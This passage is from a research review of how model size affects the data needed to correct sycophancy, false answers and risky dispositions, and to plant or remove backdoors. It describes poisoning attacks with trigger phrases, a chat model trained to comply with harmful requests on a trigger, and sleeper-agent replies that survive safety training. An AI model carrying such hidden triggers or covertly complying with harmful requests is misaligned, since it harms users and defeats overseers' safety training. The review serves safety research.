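The second figure overstates the advantage of larger models because the models started at different error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest model's rate had to fall only two percentage points to reach the target. When Canale measured how many examples it took to halve each model's own error rate, the advantage across the full range of sizes shrank from about 90-fold to about 8-fold, and the uncertainty was too large to classify the trend. (The 90 differs from the 185 because this comparison didn't require a confirming second test.) Models of every size started with between 37% and 48% risky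 answers, and the exponent for risky answers barely changed under a relative target. The risky-answer results are therefore better evidence that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples.

Much of that advantage comes from the smaller models in the range. The table shows the exponents for the number of examples, for different sets of model sizes. Each is his exponent for compute minus one.

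| Sizes included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion | −1.05 | −0.52 |
| 3 to 72 billion | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| 7 to 72 billion | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Slope of a curved fit at 72 billion | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the fitted amount of data needed to override risky dispositions falls by a factor of only about 2.5. The curve is nearly flat at the largest sizes, although the 95% interval for its slope runs from −0.37 to 0.33. The 0.5-billion-parameter model met the targets in only one of its six runs on these two dispositions, because training damaged its general knowledge. Part of the steep slope therefore reflects a model too small to be retrained without that damage.

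In a replication on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the trend for risky dispositions again depended on the smallest model. The exponent was −0.70 with that model and −0.15 without it, and the second figure is statistically compatible with no trend. The advantage for false answers, however, remained without the smallest model and also under a relative target.

Sycophancy is the best test of whether a stronger habit takes more data to override, because it was the only one of the three habits that grew with model size. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model matched the persona's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, mostly because of questions about politics. In the first run at 72 billion parameters, the correction took between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than at 14 or 32 billion. Canale then added two more runs, and both needed only 128 to 256. With all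 three runs included, the exponent for examples was −0.17, too uncertain to classify. The larger models evidently didn't need many more examples to correct their stronger habit, perhaps because they also learned faster.

These results come from one researcher's pilot, which used one training method and two closely related model families. The sizes within a family also differ in their pretraining settings. Every question had two options, and the score came from the probabilities of the letters A and B, so some of the correction may be adaptation to the format. Training on true answers lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 points on average, and training on safe dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14, which suggests that the models learned something common to both tests. Format alone can't explain these drops, because training against sycophancy in the same format barely changed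 either rate.

### Learning new text

The idea that larger models need less fine-tuning data has an older and more general form. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained on Python alone. They defined the "effective data transferred" $D_T$ as the additional Python the second kind of model would need to match the first. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed

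$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ the number of parameters. The fitted values were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, so pretraining was worth several hundred times the actual fine-tuning data.

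Holding $D_T$ fixed turns this into a statement about how much data a larger model needs:

$$D_F \propto N^{-\beta/\alpha} \approx N^{-2.1}$$

A model ten times as large would need only about 1/130 as much Python, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 1/100. This slope is far steeper than either of Canale's, which makes sense because knowing English mostly helps a model learn Python. The law therefore measures how useful the earlier training is, not how hard an earlier habit is to replace.

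Pretraining on English hurt models with about 1 million parameters when they were then fine-tuned on more than 100 million characters of Python. Some could not catch up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 to 100 times the data that normally brings a model close to its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. It is their closest result to a prior that resists fine-tuning, and it appeared in the smallest models. However, they had not tuned the fine-tuning settings, and they leave open whether large models would do the same.

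A more recent experiment suggests that adding examples helps models of every size about equally. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss of Qwen3 models by about 20% on a dataset about leasing and 8% on one about security. The percentages were nearly identical at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models had lower losses throughout.

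Larger models can still need fewer examples to reach a fixed target. If the loss follows a power law and tripling the data lowers it by 20%, a model that starts with a 10% lower loss reaches any given loss with about 40% fewer examples. This advantage comes from the model's better starting point. The truthfulness results changed in a similar way when the target was set relative to each model's starting point.

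### Planting and removing a triggered response

Some researchers measure data requirements by planting a backdoor, a new behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Instances of the behaviour are easy to count, and the models did not have it before it was planted.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. A few of the documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

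The clean documents never contained the trigger, so, like the silent examples in the shipping experiment, they provided no evidence about how to respond to it. The result therefore contradicts the counting model only if that model is taken to mean that the share of all documents matters. There was also no established habit for the planted documents to override, so the result doesn't mean that 250 documents could override a pretrained disposition in a 13-billion-parameter model.

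Souly and colleagues came closer to an override in a fine-tuning version of the experiment, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed to teach this behavior. The result was again narrow, since the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

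Removing a planted response also takes about the same number of examples at every model size, if the training data include the trigger. Canale trained five Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give a hostile reply to a trigger, then trained them on normal answers. When half the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the reply at all five sizes. When no prompts contained it, 4,096 examples were not enough to remove the reply at four of the five sizes. A small experiment in the blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) had a similar result for known triggers. A thousand examples planted a similar reply and another thousand removed it, with little difference between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

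These data requirements stay flat as models grow, while those for truthfulness and risky dispositions fall. One possible reason is that a fixed reply to a fixed phrase is simple enough for even a small model to learn quickly. Correcting a disposition requires generalising from the training questions to new ones, which larger models usually do better.

### Forgetting under unrelated data

Larger models seem to have a clearer advantage in retaining what they have learned when the new data are about something else. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks to recognise five kinds of picture and then five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million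 lost less than 0.5%.

Size made no clear difference in networks without pretraining. In pretrained networks, the internal representations of different classes overlapped less as the networks grew, which might explain why training on new classes disturbed the old ones less. The language experiments in that work were preliminary, but Bethune and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models. Smaller models fine-tuned on scientific papers lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger models retained more.

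Part of this advantage exists because a million tokens is less training per parameter for a large model than for a small one. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), fine-tuning on the same token budget raised loss by 3.1 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters but by only 0.10 in one with 12 billion. When the researchers extended the budget, the large models forgot too.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measures the delay. The researchers trained OLMo models on leaked test questions, which raised the larger model's accuracy by 17 points on average, and then continued ordinary pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model has 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion one, and the two forgetting curves matched when the larger model had seen 5.9 times as many tokens. Each token also needs 5.9 times as much compute, so forgetting took about 35 times as much compute.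 Two models are too few to establish a law, but the result is consistent with the Pythia experiment's finding that tokens per parameter matter more than total tokens.

If dispositions fade the way test answers do, larger models would need proportionally more unrelated training before they lost a disposition. That would help a developer who wants to preserve one, but larger models also tend to get more later training, which could offset the advantage.

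### Disagreements that remain

To make the main results comparable, each row of the table shows how much fine-tuning data a model would need relative to a model one-tenth its size, if the fitted trend held over that range.

| What the experiment measured | Later data needed at 10 times the size |
|---|---|
| Learning Python after English (Hernandez and colleagues) | About 1/130 |
| Correcting false answers (Canale) | About 1/11 |
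| Correcting risky dispositions (Canale) | About 1/3 |
| Correcting sycophancy (Canale) | About 2/3, very uncertain |
| Planting a triggered response (Souly and colleagues) | About the same |
| Removing one, with the trigger in the data (Canale) | About the same |
| Forgetting leaked test questions (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*) | About 10 times as much |

Sorting the results this way resolves most of the apparent conflict about size. Larger models need fewer examples, or about as many, when the examples directly address the behaviour, but more when the examples are about something else. Both of the original expectations can therefore be right about the same model. The faster initial reversal that Ji and colleagues saw in larger models is an instance of the first case, because their second stage trained directly against the behaviour.

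Sorting doesn't resolve a disagreement over whether larger models forget less than smaller ones at equal performance on the new task. Ramasesh and colleagues plotted networks' best accuracy on the new pictures for each level of accuracy on the old ones, and larger networks still did better. Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison in language models fine-tuned on science questions and found the same trade-off at every size they tried. Both large and small models lost a substantial part of their earlier abilities in reaching high accuracy on the questions.

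*CapTrack* (2026) also found no consistent relation between size and forgetting in post-trained language models, except that smaller models more readily lost a few abilities, such as citing sources. Training time may partly explain the disagreement. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and cites a case where longer training eliminated the benefit of scale. But nobody seems to have run the image and language experiments under matched conditions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

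The evidence is also divided on whether larger models retain a planted response better when later training does not include the trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that hidden responses survived safety training best in their largest models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the same trend for behaviour planted in pretraining in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. After the same clean post-training, the behaviour still appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 93% at 4 billion. Larger models may have learned the behaviour better initially, so this difference can't be attributed to persistence alone.

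The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication of Hubinger and colleagues' work that got less orderly results. According to the post, the original comparison across sizes covered only reinforcement learning. The replication used supervised fine-tuning on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the planted reply from one of three 70-billion-parameter models and from neither of the two smaller ones. Training on pirate-style answers removed it from all three large models and mostly from one small one. The other small model kept it even when the researchers retrained all its parameters.

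The post treats this as weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant to SFT, but notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Training settings had very large effects, and tripling the learning rate cut the number of pirate-style training steps the large models needed by more than a factor of ten. The pirate training only suppressed the reply, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

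Because the optimizer and the learning rate have effects of that size, two model sizes can't establish a trend. If larger models do retain the planted response better, a plausible reason is that they tie it more precisely to its trigger, so training on other prompts disturbs it less. Consistent with this, larger models in the small Qwen2.5 experiment mostly gave fewer hostile replies to prompts without the trigger. Canale's runs with an unknown trigger don't settle whether persistence increases with size. The reply disappeared at 3 billion parameters but survived at both smaller and larger sizes, and his method froze the planted adapter, so later training could counteract it but not change it.

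### A method tuned at one size

A method can also appear to depend on model size because nobody tuned its training settings for the other sizes. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to stop models from generalising bad behaviour from their fine-tuning data. They first trained a base model on documents saying that AIs may act unsafely in one special context, marked by an invented token, but behave well everywhere else. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special context, and then tested it without the token.

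At 120 billion parameters, the resulting model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. Its average misalignment rate on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. The same settings did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, they lowered broad misalignment but had little effect on risky advice.

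The results don't follow a smooth trend with size, and the researchers had tuned the amount and type of data only for the middle model. In a separate series at 120 billion parameters, 10 million tokens of these documents did little, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion brought the rate of risky advice back up from 26% to 38%. If an intermediate amount is best, 300 million tokens could easily be too many for one model size and too few for another.

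The protection worked in the 120-billion-parameter model, but it was also incomplete there. Telling that model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented token, raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. A simpler method, which told the model during fine-tuning that it was a harmful assistant, reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. At 550 billion parameters, but not at 120 billion, documents about harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The documents may therefore work differently in the larger model, and the obvious next experiment would be to search for the best settings separately at each size.
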